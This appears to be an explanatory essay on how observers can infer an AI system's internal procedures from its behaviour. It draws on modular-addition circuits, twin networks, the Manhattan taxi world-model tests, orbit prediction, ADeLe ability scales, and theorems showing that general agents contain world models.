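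The method works less well when the two numbers are far apart on the circle, because their midpoint is closer to the centre. The midpoint of 8 and 6 is 87% of the way from the centre to the rim, but the midpoint of 9 and 5 is only halfway out. The numbers 10 and 4 are opposite each other, so their midpoint is the centre, which lies on every line and so can't be used to find the sum. Networks avoid this problem by using several circles with the numbers in different orders, so that a pair on opposite sides of one circle can be closer together on another.

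For the inputs *a* and *b* at angles *x* and *y*, and a candidate answer at angle *z*, each circle contributes these scores:

- *Clock:* cos(*x* + *y* − *z*)
- *Pizza:* |cos((*x* − *y*)/2)| × cos(*x* + *y* − *z*)

Both procedures give the right answer the highest score, except when the pizza's first factor is zero. An observer who sees only the winning answer therefore can't tell them apart, but one who sees the scores might be able to, because the pizza's score for the right answer also depends on how far apart the inputs are.

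Zhong and colleagues found a sharp switch between the two procedures as they varied the networks' width and the strength of attention, the part of a network that combines information from different positions in the input. The networks often ran several imperfect versions of the pizza procedure in parallel, and some learned more complicated procedures.

How different the two procedures are depends on the level of detail at which they are described. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) reports that both kinds of network carry out an approximate version of the Chinese remainder theorem, which identifies a number from its remainders. For example, 2 is the only number from 0 to 11 that leaves a remainder of 2 when divided by 3 and also when divided by 4. In one pizza network that wraps round at 59, a neuron that responds strongly to some number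 also responds to the numbers four above and four below it. Its group of neurons can narrow the answer to a set of roughly evenly spaced candidates, and groups with other spacings narrow it further. The study found the same pattern in a clock network. At that level the two networks share an algorithm, although they differ in how they combine the two inputs.

### How much evidence a trial provides

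The preprint *Same behavior, different mechanism* (He, Wu and colleagues, 2026) calculates how many trials an experimenter needs to establish a claim about a mechanism, such as that at most three parts of a network carry some piece of information. The experimenter has to rule out every conceivable mechanism that would make the claim false.

A trial helps to rule out a rival if the true mechanism and the rival give its outcomes different probabilities. He and colleagues measure this with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, written KL. For each outcome, one takes the logarithm of how many times likelier it is under the true mechanism than under the rival, and then averages over the outcomes that the true mechanism produces. The *information distance* D\* is the evidence per trial against the rival that is hardest to rule out, when the experimenter divides the trials among the available experiments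 in the best possible way:

D\*(θ) = max<sub>*w*</sub> inf<sub>θ′</sub> Σ<sub>*a*</sub> *w<sub>a</sub>* KL(*P*<sub>θ</sub><sup>*a*</sup> ‖ *P*<sub>θ′</sub><sup>*a*</sup>)

Here θ is the true mechanism, θ′ ranges over the mechanisms under which the claim is false, *w<sub>a</sub>* is the share of trials spent on experiment *a*, and *P*<sub>θ</sub><sup>*a*</sup> is the probability distribution of that experiment's outcomes under θ. If the experimenter will accept a probability α of asserting a false claim, establishing a true claim takes at least log(1/α)/D\* trials on average.

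For example, if a coin lands heads 75% of the time and the claim is that it favours heads, the closest rival is a fair coin, which gives a D\* of about 0.13. With α at 5%, the minimum is 23 tosses. For a coin that lands heads 51% of the time, D\* falls to about 0.0002 and the minimum rises to roughly 15,000. If the claim is instead about the metal in the coin, and the metal has no effect on how it lands, D\* is zero. Then, however many times the coin is tossed, any rule that limits false assertions to 5% will also assert the true claim at most 5% of the time.

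He and colleagues prove that an experimenter who knows nothing about the mechanism beforehand can approach the minimum as α becomes very small. Their procedure needs more than the minimum at ordinary error levels. In one of their simulations, with α at about 5%, it needed 4.65 times the minimum.

### A network and its twin

He and colleagues construct two small systems with the same behaviour to show that D\* can be zero for a question about how a network computes. One is a recurrent network, in which four units feed back into one another. Each unit reads the other three and switches on if an odd number of them are on. The units follow this rule only 78%, 80%, 83% and 85% of the time. The observer sets the first unit, lets the network update twice, and then reads the first unit.

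With "off" written as 1 and "on" as −1, each unit computes the product of the other three. Over two updates, the starting value of every unit except the first enters the product twice and cancels out. The first unit's value enters three times, which is the same as once. The output therefore equals the input, apart from noise, and the two agree 57.8% of the time whatever the other units' starting values.

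The other system is a chain with no feedback. Each unit after the first copies the one before it with 69.7% reliability. After two updates the signal has reached the third unit, which also matches the input 57.8% of the time.

He and colleagues compare the two by their integrated information, a quantity from a disputed theory of consciousness. It measures how much of a system's influence over its own past and next states would be lost if the system were cut into parts in the least damaging way. The recurrent network scores 0.28 bits and the chain scores zero. For an observer who can only set the input and read the output after two updates, D\* is zero for the claim that the system is integrated, because the chain behaves identically but is not integrated. If the observer can also record a single interior unit, about 17 trials give odds of 20 to 1 in favour of the right system. Recording all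 four units reduces that to about four trials.

An observer can also tell the two systems apart by reading the output at another time. If the chain's output comes from the unit that the signal has reached by then, the two systems' output probabilities differ by up to 0.477 after one update and by up to 0.074 after three. But this doesn't make behavioural testing reliable in general. He and colleagues prove that for any delay the observer chooses, every recurrent network of this kind has a feed-forward twin that matches it at that delay. The twin is built by adding a copy of all the units for each update and having each copy feed the next. A four-unit network observed after 1,000 updates needs a twin of 4,004 units, which is tiny compared with a table of 10⁵⁰⁰ prompts. Size limits that rule out Block's machine may therefore still allow the twin.

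### Equal accuracy, different circuits

The twins are artificial, so He and colleagues also compared networks that had learned the same task independently. They trained 30 small recurrent networks to read six binary digits one at a time and output whether the number of 1s so far was odd or even. All 30 reached 100% accuracy.

The researchers tested which of a network's six hidden units carried the answer by running the network on two different beginnings of a sequence, copying the values of some units from one run into the other, and letting the network continue. If it continued as though it had been given the beginning that supplied the values, those units carried the answer. The circuit size is the smallest number of units for which this works more than 90% of the time. Ten networks had a circuit size of two, nineteen had three and one had four.

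These numbers show that the networks distribute the information differently, but not that they follow different algorithms. Two networks could both track whether the count so far is odd or even, one using two units and the other three. The measured circuit size also depends on the 90% threshold. During training, one network's circuit size dropped from four to three when its best set of three units rose just above the threshold, while the network's accuracy stayed at 100%.

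The comparison of language models has similar limits. It used GPT-2 small, which OpenAI released in 2019, and five models with the same architecture that Stanford researchers had trained with one recipe. Those five differed only in their random seed, the number that sets their starting weights and other random choices in training. The task was to continue sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", where the answer is Mary. The models were right 98.9% to 99.8% of the time. He and colleagues swapped the outputs of attention heads, the components that move information between words, and found that GPT-2 small needed three of its 144 heads and the other five models needed two each.

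When they raised the threshold to 95%, three of the five models needed two heads and the other two needed three. The random seed changed the details of the circuits, but training often put the relevant heads in similar places. At the 90% threshold, four of the five models relied on one head in layer 8 and one in layer 10, and the fifth used layers 8 and 9. He and colleagues went on to certify claims about circuits in language models of up to 7.6 billion parameters, using interventions that an outside observer could not perform.

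### When the difference shows

Two models can be equally accurate without behaving identically. If each is right 99% of the time, they may still be wrong on different sentences, and they may respond quite differently to text unrelated to the task. The clock and pizza networks can be compared more strictly because their task has a small, fixed set of possible inputs. With numbers that wrap round at 59, there are only 3,481 possible pairs, and a researcher can check them all. Similarly, there are only 64 sequences of six binary digits. Two networks that pass every test on such a task give the same answer to every possible input.

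Systems that behave alike may still respond differently when someone changes their internals. In *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* (2025), Akarsh Kumar, Jeff Clune, Joel Lehman and Kenneth Stanley studied networks that each draw a single picture by taking a pixel's coordinates and returning its colour. Some came from Picbreeder, a website where visitors bred pictures by repeatedly choosing the ones they liked. The researchers trained other networks conventionally to draw the same pictures, and the results looked almost identical. In the Picbreeder network that draws a skull, changing one weight could open the skull's mouth or close an eye. Similar changes in the conventionally trained network distorted the picture in ways that made little sense.

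They describe the trained network's representation as *fractured*, because it splits what should be one piece of information into disconnected parts, and *entangled*, because it mixes information that should be separate. They suspect that large models have the same problem, and that it makes further learning and original work harder. Their comparison covers only a few pictures, however, and the Picbreeder networks had an unusual history of human selection. Still, the comparison shows that a network can produce nearly perfect outputs without the tidy internal structure an observer might expect.

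Most tasks people give to AI systems have too many possible inputs to check. We can be certain that two mechanisms will agree on new inputs only if we can prove that they compute the same function, as Anderson could for his matched theories. For example, a table of two-digit sums gives the same answers as a carrying procedure when both numbers have two digits, but it has no entry for 100 + 1.

A decimal adder and a binary adder give the same answer to every sum as long as both have enough digits to hold it. If the decimal adder keeps three digits and the binary adder keeps ten, they agree on every total up to 999. Given 600 + 600, the decimal adder drops the thousands digit and returns 200, while the binary adder drops the 1,024s digit and returns 176. These wrong answers are clues to the procedure each adder uses.

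## Inferring a procedure from errors and unfamiliar cases

Psychologists usually can't see inside their subjects either, so they have long used wrong answers to infer how people solve problems. A particular wrong answer is more informative than a correct one because only a few procedures would produce it, while any procedure that works would produce the correct answer.

A child who says that 62 − 38 is 36 has probably taken the smaller digit from the larger in each column, regardless of which is on top. A child following that rule would answer 45 to 81 − 46, and if this child does, the first error was probably not a careless slip. In the 1970s John Seely Brown and Richard Burton catalogued many such faulty procedures in schoolchildren's subtraction.

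Response times can distinguish between procedures that make no errors. In 1972, Guy Groen and John Parkman timed six- and seven-year-olds adding single digits. The time depended on the smaller number, so 6 + 2 and 2 + 6 took about the same time and 6 + 3 took longer, as we'd expect if children start from the larger number and count up, at about 0.4 seconds per count. Adults showed the same pattern at 0.02 seconds per count, which is too fast for counting. But an average can combine times from different procedures. Groen and Parkman suggested that adults usually remember the answer and count in about one case in twenty, which would produce an average of 0.02 seconds per count.

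Timing is less useful with language models. A typical model does roughly the same amount of computation for each token whether the sum is easy or hard, and the delay a user sees also depends on how busy the provider's computers are. Models that reason in writing take longer on some questions, but mainly because they write more.

Psychologists also study people with brain damage. If a patient can subtract but not multiply, multiplication may just be harder. If a second patient can multiply but not subtract, difficulty can't explain both cases, and the two skills probably depend on partly different processes. This pattern is called a double dissociation. Stanislas Dehaene and Laurent Cohen reported one for multiplication and subtraction in 1997, and inferred that people recite multiplication tables from verbal memory but subtract using a sense of quantity. A double dissociation isn't conclusive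 evidence of separate processes, however. David Plaut showed in 1995 that damaging a single artificial network could produce one between concrete and abstract words, although no part of the network was reserved for either. Someone with only external access to a network can't damage it, but they can look for two models with opposite strengths.

The altered task, a new version of the problem on which rival procedures give different answers, is the tool that transfers best to AI. For example, the sum 100 + 1 can distinguish a system that adds from one that looks up answers in a table of two-digit sums, because the table has no entry for it. An altered task only works if the observer has already thought of the rival procedures and worked out what each would do.

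### Two adders and a long chain of carries

Suppose an observer suspects that a system adds in one of two ways, each with a limit:

- *Carrying.* The system works from right to left, as at school, but can carry only five times in one sum. It drops any later carry.
- *Looking ahead.* The system works out each digit separately. It adds the digit's own column and then checks up to three columns to the right to see whether a carry will arrive. A column that adds up to 10 or more sends a carry, and one that adds up to 8 or less doesn't. A column that adds up to 9 sends one only if it receives one, so the system checks the next column along. If it finds three 9s in a row, it assumes that no carry is coming.

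Both procedures get every sum right when the numbers have at most three digits. Longer sums separate them:

| Sum | Correct answer | Carrying | Looking ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 44,445 + 55,555 | 100,000 | 100,000 | 90,000 |
| 4,444,445 + 5,555,555 | 10,000,000 | 9,000,000 | 9,990,000 |
| 151,515,151,515 + 151,515,151,515 | 303,030,303,030 | 203,030,303,030 | 303,030,303,030 |

In the first two sums, a carry from the last column has to travel all the way to the front. The look-ahead adder doesn't check that many columns. The carrying adder handles five carries but drops the sixth, so both adders get the second sum wrong, in different places. The third sum has six carries, none of which travels more than one column, so the carrying adder fails again while the look-ahead adder gets it right.

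Random testing would expose the carrying adder quickly, since more than half of all twelve-digit sums need six or more carries. But the look-ahead adder fails on fewer than one in 200 twelve-digit sums because long runs of 9s are rare, so an observer has to build those runs on purpose to find its errors.

Even then, the errors don't completely determine the procedure. A third system might add all the columns at once and then pass any carries one place to the left, three times over. It would give the same answer as the look-ahead adder to every sum, including 9,990,000 for the second, so the errors show how far a carry can travel but not which procedure moves it.

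### A taxi model and its map of Manhattan

In the adding example, the observer started with specific rival procedures. With a trained network, it is often easier to start with the procedure it should have learned and look for departures from it. Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024) did this in *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, using networks they trained on directions for taxi journeys in Manhattan. Each journey consisted of a start, a destination and a list of compass directions. The researchers never showed the networks a map of the 4,580 intersections and 9,846 streets. They wanted to know whether the networks had acquired a world model, an internal representation of how an environment changes and responds to actions, which here would amount to a street map.

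Nearly all the next turns the networks predicted were legal. The network trained on shortest routes also found the shortest route on 97% of new journeys.

However, legal turns are weak evidence that a system has an internal map. Vafa and colleagues illustrate this with a version of Connect Four that has 1,000 rows and continues until the board is full. Because columns are rarely full, a program that picks one of the seven at random makes a legal move in more than 99% of positions, even though it keeps no record of the board.

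A better test comes from a theorem that John Myhill and Anil Nerode proved in the 1950s. Two sequences of inputs lead to the same state of the smallest finite automaton exactly when the same continuations are legal after both. Angluin's L\* algorithm relies on this when it uses test words to tell states apart. For a taxi, two routes to the same intersection, with the same destination still ahead, must allow the same onward journeys. Two routes that end at different intersections must allow different onward journeys, though the difference may appear only after many turns.

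The researchers tested both requirements, using scores that would be 1 for the true map. The network trained on shortest routes scored 0.10 for allowing the same continuations from the same place, and it picked up only 20% of the continuations that should have distinguished different places. A network trained on random wanderings scored 0.50 on the first test and 100% on the second.

Vafa and colleagues then drew the map that this second network's routes implied. Their method kept the real intersections and used real streets wherever it could. It still had to add flyovers above other streets and streets with impossible directions, such as one labelled northwest that ran east. To check whether stray mistakes could explain this, they took correct routes and mislabelled turns at the network's error rate. The map drawn from those routes looked much more like Manhattan.

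They also forced the networks to take detours. When they replaced 1% of turns with other legal ones, the network trained on shortest routes completed about two thirds of journeys, down from 99%. The network trained on random wanderings still completed 97% when they replaced half of its turns at random. This was the network whose map looked so strange, so an incoherent map doesn't always lead to failure in use. The drawing shows that no sensible street map fits all the routes the network produces. It doesn't show what is inside the network, which may not store anything like a map.

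To compute the two scores, the researchers needed more than the networks' ordinary answers. They used the probabilities that the networks gave to each next turn, and they had the true map for comparison. An outsider can repeat the detour test more easily, because anyone can tell a system that a street is closed and see which route it takes.

### Accurate orbits without Newton's law

Johannes Kepler predicted the positions of planets by fitting ellipses to their orbits. Isaac Newton later explained the ellipses with a law of gravitation, which also applied to problems unrelated to planets. A network that predicts orbits could be fitting their shapes, as Kepler did, or using a more general law, as Newton did. *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (Vafa, Chang and colleagues, 2025) tested this by training a network on ten million simulated solar systems. Its predictions of planets' positions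 had an *R*² above 0.9999, where 1 is perfect.

Newton's law says that the force between a planet and its sun is

*F* = *G* *m*₁*m*₂ / *r*²,

where *m*₁ and *m*₂ are their masses, *r* is the distance between them and *G* is a constant. If the network already represented these quantities, a small number of examples should be enough to teach it to predict forces. The researchers therefore fine-tuned it, which means training it a little further, on examples of forces. They then used symbolic regression, a search for a formula that fits a set of numbers, to find the law its new predictions followed. Five samples of solar systems produced five different formulas. One was *F* ∝ cos(cos(2.19*m*₁)), and none was Newton's.

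The search itself worked, since it recovered Newton's law all five times when the researchers gave the true masses, positions and velocities to a simple method that copies the most similar known cases. This comparison favoured the simple method, though, because the network had to infer the masses. A planet's own mass barely affects its orbit, so the positions alone don't reveal it. Vafa and colleagues reduced this problem by including two forces from every test system in the fine-tuning data, which left only the distance to account for. They also trained a network on pairs of bodies with similar masses, and the resulting formula was still wrong. *From Kepler to Newton* (2026) examines what causes this failure.

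Showing that a network doesn't use Newton's law doesn't show what it does use. Vafa and colleagues got closer to an answer with the board game Othello. They took networks trained to predict legal moves and fine-tuned them to output the whole board. The predicted boards were often wrong, but they frequently allowed the same legal moves as the real ones. The networks seemed to group together positions that allow the same moves, and their original training required no finer distinction.

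Fine-tuning gives an observer more access than queries do, because it changes the weights. But the observer doesn't have to read the weights, and some companies sell fine-tuning as a service, so the method falls somewhere between external and internal access. The researchers couldn't fine-tune three commercial models, OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, so they prompted them instead. They gave each model 450 positions of a planet and the force at ten of them, labelled only as "outcomes", and asked it to predict the remaining outcomes. Most of the predictions were poor, even though the models' training data included plenty of physics. This small test measured whether the models could recognise an unlabelled case of a law, which is a different capability from knowing the law.

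### Rating tasks and systems on the same scales

The taxi and orbit studies each compare one network with one known procedure. Users of general-purpose models more often want to know which unfamiliar tasks a model will fail and what the failures have in common. *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues, 2025) addresses these questions with ADeLe, a method that rates tasks and models on shared scales.

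GPT-4o, a language model, rated 16,108 questions from 20 existing benchmarks on 18 demands that a question can make, such as logical reasoning, knowledge of natural science and how unusual the question is. It used a scoring guide for each demand, with levels from 0 to "5 or above". On a sample of the questions, its ratings agreed well with those of five people.

To measure a model's ability on one scale, Zhou and colleagues select questions whose demand on that scale is at least as high as on any other. They then fit a curve to the model's success rate at each level of demand. The model's ability is the level at which it has a 50% chance of success. Llama-3.1-405B, for example, scores 4.3 for knowledge of natural science. Unlike a percentage on a benchmark, this number shouldn't fall just because someone adds more hard questions.

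They trained a separate statistical model for each of 15 language models. Each statistical model estimates the chance that its language model will answer a question correctly, using the question's 18 ratings plus one for how hard the answer is to guess. They measured accuracy by AUROC, the probability that the statistical model ranks a question the language model gets right above one it gets wrong. Random guessing scores 0.5.

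| Questions to predict | ADeLe ratings | Fine-tuned language model reading the question |
|---|---|---|
| From familiar tasks | 0.84 | 0.84 |
| From new tasks | 0.81 | 0.79 |
| From new benchmarks | 0.75 | 0.69 |

The ratings have a greater advantage on the least familiar questions, where an observer most needs help, but they are also somewhat less accurate there. Microsoft's *ADeLe*, a summary for general readers, reports about 88% accuracy on new tasks for models such as GPT-4o. The closest figure in the 2025 study is an AUROC of 0.88 for GPT-4o on familiar tasks, which doesn't mean that 88% of predictions were correct. On new tasks, GPT-4o's AUROC was 0.85.

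The profiles can also reveal opposite strengths. Knowledge scores depended mostly on a model's size, while models trained to write out their reasoning scored higher on logic and quantitative reasoning, even when fairly small. This resembles a double dissociation and suggests that knowledge and reasoning depend on partly different things, though it doesn't show what those things are.

Zhou and colleagues say that their method allows causal explanation. If a question demands level 4 on some scale and the model's ability is 2, they attribute the failure to insufficient ability. But they calculated that ability from the model's successes and failures, so the explanation can become circular, like that of Molière's student doctor, who says that opium puts people to sleep because it has a "dormitive virtue". An ability score is more useful than the doctor's answer because it predicts results on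 new questions and indicates which feature of a question makes it hard, but it leaves out the steps by which the model answers. The look-ahead adder and the one that passes carries along three times give the same answer to every sum, so they must have the same score on every scale.

A low score may not reflect a lack of ability. Zhou and colleagues found that Babbage-002 and Davinci-002, two old models not trained to follow instructions, often repeated the question instead of trying to solve it. *Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (2026) argues for measuring what a system tends to do (its propensities) as well as what it can do.

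### Giving the problem to a language model

Thinking of rival procedures and designing questions to separate them takes a lot of work, some of which a language model might do. Geng, Arumugam and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Are Large Language Models Reliable AI Scientists?* on three kinds of black box: short programs that turn a list of numbers into one number, rules that generate strings of letters, and an equation from economics for comparing baskets of goods. In their main experiments, GPT-4o had to describe the program or rule in words, or estimate the numbers in the equation, so success required something close to an explicit account of how the black box worked.

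In the passive version, GPT-4o received between 2 and 100 randomly chosen examples. Its performance peaked at about ten examples and then levelled off. Bayesian programs, which weigh every hypothesis in a set against the evidence, kept improving with more examples. Human reviewers examined GPT-4o's worst failures and found that it made up needlessly complicated rules in 17 of 20 failures on programs and ignored some of the evidence in 16 of 20 failures on equations.

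In the active version, GPT-4o started with ten examples and could then choose up to 50 queries. Being able to query helped with all three kinds of box. One box generated strings with some number of A's, the same number of B's and twice as many C's. No finite automaton can follow this rule for strings of every length, so L\* couldn't have learned it. GPT-4o first suggested that the numbers of A's and B's could vary. It tried ABCCCC, which the box rejected, and AABBCCCC, which the box accepted. After a few more queries, it stated the correct rule.

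The queries might have helped because they produced better data, or because making them led GPT-4o to check its own ideas. Geng and colleagues separated these explanations with a method from research on human learning. They gave the queries and answers from one run to a fresh copy of GPT-4o, which could only read them. This copy did worse than the one that had made the queries, so the data alone can't account for the improvement. Llama-3.3-70B also gained less from GPT-4o's queries than from its own. A query that tests one investigator's hypothesis may be of little use to an investigator with a different one.

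Letting GPT-4o analyse the evidence before it asked more questions also raised its score on programs from 43.4 to 50.8. Making it write its hypothesis as Python code lowered the score to 19.2, although the boxes were themselves programs.

GPT-4o came out in 2024 and today's models are far more capable, so these scores are a poor guide to how well a current model would do. The boxes were also easier to work out than a real AI system. Each followed a short rule without noise, and the researchers knew the rule, so they could check the answer. A trained network may follow no rule short enough to state, and nobody has a known correct answer to check a proposed rule against.

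## What success at a task implies about internal structure

Errors narrow down the procedures a system might be using. Some researchers argue that success is informative too, because any system that does well across enough tasks must contain a model of the world it acts in, whatever its design. The roboticist Rodney Brooks argued the opposite in 1991. He thought a robot could behave intelligently by reacting to what it senses, without building an internal model, because the world is its own best model. If Brooks was wrong, an observer could infer something about a system's internal structure just from how well it performs.

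### The good regulator theorem

Conant and Ashby (1970), in *Every good regulator of a system must be a model of that system*, tried to prove that successful control requires a model. A regulator is anything that acts to keep an outcome steady, such as an airport control tower or the part of a cow's brain that controls its temperature. The regulator responds to the system's state with an action, and the state and action together produce an outcome. They define successful regulation as making the entropy of the outcomes, a measure of how spread out they are, as low as possible. The entropy is zero if the outcome is always the same.

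Conant and Ashby proved that the simplest regulator to reach the lowest outcome entropy always responds to a given state with the same action. Suppose a regulator varies its action in the same state. If the actions lead to different outcomes, it could lower the entropy by taking the action with the more common outcome more often, so it isn't optimal. If they lead to the same outcome, it can drop all but one without changing the result, so it isn't the simplest. Conant and Ashby call the resulting rule, with one action for each state, a model of the system.

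Sometimes the word "model" fits. A heater that keeps a room at 20 °C has to add 20 degrees when it is 0 °C outside and 15 when it is 5 °C, so anyone watching the heater can work out the temperature outdoors. But someone who wants a dark room can keep the shutters closed whatever the weather. The outcome never varies and the rule gives one action for each kind of weather, so "always closed" is a model of the weather by this definition, even though the shutters reveal nothing about it. Low entropy also doesn't guarantee a good result, since a heater that holds the room at a steady 60 °C regulates it perfectly but leaves it far too hot.

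John Wentworth's 2021 post *Fixing the Good Regulator Theorem* is a standard reference for criticism of Conant and Ashby's theorem, and the mathematician John Baez has also questioned whether their paper proves what its title claims. Conant and Ashby noted that some regulators that are not models do equally well, though they thought such regulators were needlessly complicated. In *A “Good Regulator Theorem” for Embodied Agents*, Virgo, Biehl and colleagues (2025) add that artificial life research has produced many systems that do their tasks with no apparent model, and they develop the theorem's idea differently.

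The shutters can follow a trivial rule because they perform only one task. Later theorems apply to agents that succeed after many changes to their environment, or at many different goals.

### Agents that cope with change

In *Robust agents learn causal world models*, Richens and Everitt (2024) argue that an agent that makes good decisions even after someone alters its environment must have learned a causal model, which records which things influence which others and how strongly. For example, low air pressure makes rain more likely and also moves a barometer's needle. Holding the needle at "low" doesn't bring rain, although past records of needles and rain would look the same if the needle did cause rain.

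Their proof works by finding the point at which the agent changes its decision. Suppose an agent bets on rain or dry weather without seeing any instruments, and scores a point if it is right. Rain normally falls on 30% of days. The observer tells the agent that a rain machine will run today with probability *m*, so the chance of rain is *m* + 0.3(1 − *m*). A perfect agent switches its bet from dry to rain when this chance reaches one half, which happens when *m* is 2/7. The observer can then calculate the 30% from the value of *m* at which the agent switched.

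The observer then repeats the test while someone holds the needle at "low", and the agent still switches at 2/7. If someone lowers the air pressure instead, which raises the natural chance of rain to 45%, the agent switches at 1/11. The observer can therefore infer from the agent's bets that pressure affects rain and the needle doesn't.

Richens and Everitt prove that in almost all tasks of this kind, if an agent is optimal under every such change, its decisions determine the full causal model of everything that affects its score. The exceptions are finely balanced tasks, such as those in which a variable changes how much the score fluctuates but never its average, and so never affects the best decision. If the agent scores slightly below the best possible, the model recovered from its decisions is approximate and may lack some weak causal links. They also prove the converse, that an agent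 with an accurate causal model can work out good decisions after any of these changes.

The agent must cope with changes to every relevant variable, which is a demanding requirement for a real system, but the observer may tell it what has changed, which makes the task easier. The proof also assumes that the agent's decision doesn't affect the environment, just as a bet on the weather doesn't affect the weather. *A Unifying Perspective on Causal World Models* (2026) cites follow-up work on tasks where the decision does affect the environment.

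### Agents that can pursue many goals

Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, keep the environment fixed and vary the goal. They make three sets of assumptions:

- *The environment* has a finite number of states, and the agent always sees which one it is in. It can get from any state to any other and has at least two actions. The probability *P* that a given action in one state leads to another state never changes.
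- *The goals* are to bring about some state or action now, at the next step or eventually. A goal can also be a sequence of these, or a choice between sequences. The depth *n* is the number of steps in the longest sequence.
- *The agent* always makes the same choice in the same circumstances. For every goal up to depth *n*, its chance of success is at least (1 − δ) times the best possible. A perfect agent has a δ of 0, and an agent with a δ of 0.5 may do half as well.

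A world model here is a table with an estimate of *P* for every state, action and result. Richens and colleagues show how to fill in this table from the agent's choices alone.

Suppose a robot works in a building with a stiff door that opens on 70% of pushes. An observer who doesn't know this figure asks the robot to press either a green or a red button and then push the door 100 times. The robot succeeds if it pressed green and the door opens at most *k* times, or if it pressed red and the door opens more than *k* times. Because the robot must commit to a button first, a capable robot chooses the one for the more likely outcome. The observer needs to see only that press and can then repeat the test with another *k*.

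| *k* | Chance of at most *k* openings | Chance of more than *k* | Better button |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 2% | 98% | red |
| 65 | 16% | 84% | red |
| 69 | 45% | 55% | red |
| 70 | 54% | 46% | green |
| 75 | 89% | 11% | green |

A perfect robot switches from red to green at 70. The procedure subtracts a half from 70 and divides by 100, giving an estimate of 0.695. A robot with a δ of 0.5 may press the wrong button when the two chances are close, but it must still press red at 67 and green at 72. Its first green press therefore comes somewhere from 68 to 72, so the estimate lies between 0.675 and 0.715.

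Each push takes two steps of the goal, one to be at the door and push it and one for the result. With the button press, 100 pushes make a goal of depth 201. The general guarantee for an estimate *P̂* is

|*P̂* − *P*| ≤ √( 2*P*(1 − *P*) / ((*n* − 1)(1 − δ)) ).

For the door, this allows an error of up to 0.046 for a perfect robot and 0.065 for one with a δ of 0.5. These limits are looser than those from the calculation above. Making the goals about four times as deep halves the permitted error. The observer repeats the procedure for every combination of state, action and result. Each question halves the range of possible *k*, so the observer needs about seven questions for each probability.

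This procedure can miss rare events. If a push breaks the door once in a thousand times, the most likely number of breakages in 100 pushes is zero, and the robot's choices are the same as if the door could never break. The robot can do well at these goals without any information about breakages, even though someone responsible for the building would want to know about them.

Agents that pursue only immediate results don't need a world model. A robot whose goal is to turn on a light at the next step presses whichever of two switches is more likely to work. It makes the same choice whether the switches work 90% and 60% of the time or 20% and 10%. Richens and colleagues prove that even a perfect agent of this kind makes choices that don't limit what any single probability could be.

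### Testing the procedure

To test this, Richens and colleagues generated an artificial environment with 20 states and 5 actions, and trained agents on 500 to 10,000 random steps in it. They used a simpler version of the procedure, which compares a run of successes with a run of failures. With goals built from up to 50 repetitions, the mean error in the recovered probabilities fell from 0.157 for the least experienced agents to 0.034 for the most experienced.

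For the most experienced agents, lengthening the goals from 100 to 600 repetitions barely helped, reducing the error from 0.032 to 0.031. These agents had tried each action in each state about 100 times on average, so what they had learned about the environment was probably off by a few percentage points, and the procedure could not recover anything more accurate. A low average failure rate was enough for the procedure to work, even though every agent failed completely at some goals, which breaks the theorem's assumption about competence.

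However, the researchers had built these agents to learn a table of probabilities and plan with it. The experiment therefore shows that the procedure can recover a world model from an agent's choices alone when the agent has one. It doesn't test the more surprising claim that an agent built without a world model would acquire one.

### Information in the choices and a model inside

Richens and colleagues acknowledge that their theorem shows only that an agent's policy, the rule that links its situation and goal to its action, encodes a world model. It doesn't show that the agent uses a model to plan. A lookup table with the right button for each *k* would pass the door test. Every entry would be "red" or "green", but the observer could work out from where the entries change that the door opens about 70% of the time. In Marr's terms, the theorem limits what the system can be computing but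 leaves its representation and algorithm open.

The observer also has to assume that the agent is competent, which is difficult to check. To know how close the robot comes to the best possible chance of success, the observer needs to know that best chance, which depends on how often the door opens. But an observer who already knows how often the door opens learns nothing about the door from the robot's choices.

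In another version, Richens and colleagues assume that the agent does nearly as well as possible according to its own beliefs. If the robot first presses green at 60, the observer infers that it believes the door opens about 60% of the time. This method can reveal mistaken beliefs, but it assumes that the robot has a world model. The robot may instead have pressed green at 60 because it miscalculated or favours the green button. Swapping the buttons would test for a colour preference, but the observer would still have to distinguish a wrong belief from a wrong calculation.

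*General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) shows that much simpler goals are enough. A perfect robot offered three openings in a row or a single failure to open chooses the openings, because 0.7³ is 0.343 and the chance of a failure is 0.3. If it is offered four openings or one failure, it chooses the failure, because 0.7⁴ is 0.24. Those two choices place the probability of opening between 0.68 and 0.72, and longer runs narrow the range further.

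Cifuentes also extends the theorem to agents that choose at random, provided δ is below one half. This limit is needed because an agent that tosses a coin to choose between the two buttons always has at least half the best chance of success, yet we can infer nothing from its choices.

Oddly, his extension of the theorem to agents that can't fully see their surroundings holds even for a robot that sees nothing. Because the goals have no deadline, a blind robot can wander at random and will eventually have pushed the door 100 times. Only the first press takes intelligence, because the robot needs to know which total is more likely. Cifuentes concludes that moving at random is good enough for these test goals, and suggests that the result may fail if the agent also has to be quick. So the goals in the proof require little of the skill we would expect of the "general agents" in the title. *What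 Capable Agents Must Know* (2026) looks for related theorems about decisions under uncertainty.

The 2024 and 2025 theorems also differ in what they recover. An agent that knows what tends to follow each action can achieve any goal in a fixed environment without knowing which of two correlated things, such as the needle and the rain, causes the other. Richens and colleagues conclude that coping with a changed environment takes strictly more knowledge than pursuing new goals in a familiar one.

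### When the goal is unknown

The observer at the door knew the robot's goal because they had set it. An observer who does not know the goal must infer it from behaviour, a problem called inverse reinforcement learning. Researchers in this field represent the goal as a reward, a number for each action in each state, and usually assume that the agent acts to collect as much reward as it can.

In 2000, Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell pointed out that many rewards fit the same behaviour. A reward of zero for every action, for example, fits any behaviour. Or suppose a woman walks past a bakery to the station every morning. She may like the smell of bread, or the bakery may just be on the shortest route. Kareem Amin and Satinder Singh showed in 2016 that an observer can settle such cases by watching an optimal agent in enough different environments. If the street closes and she takes a longer route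 that still passes the bakery, the smell probably matters to her. Some ambiguity remains because doubling every reward wouldn't change her behaviour, but this is harmless since her preferences stay in the same order.

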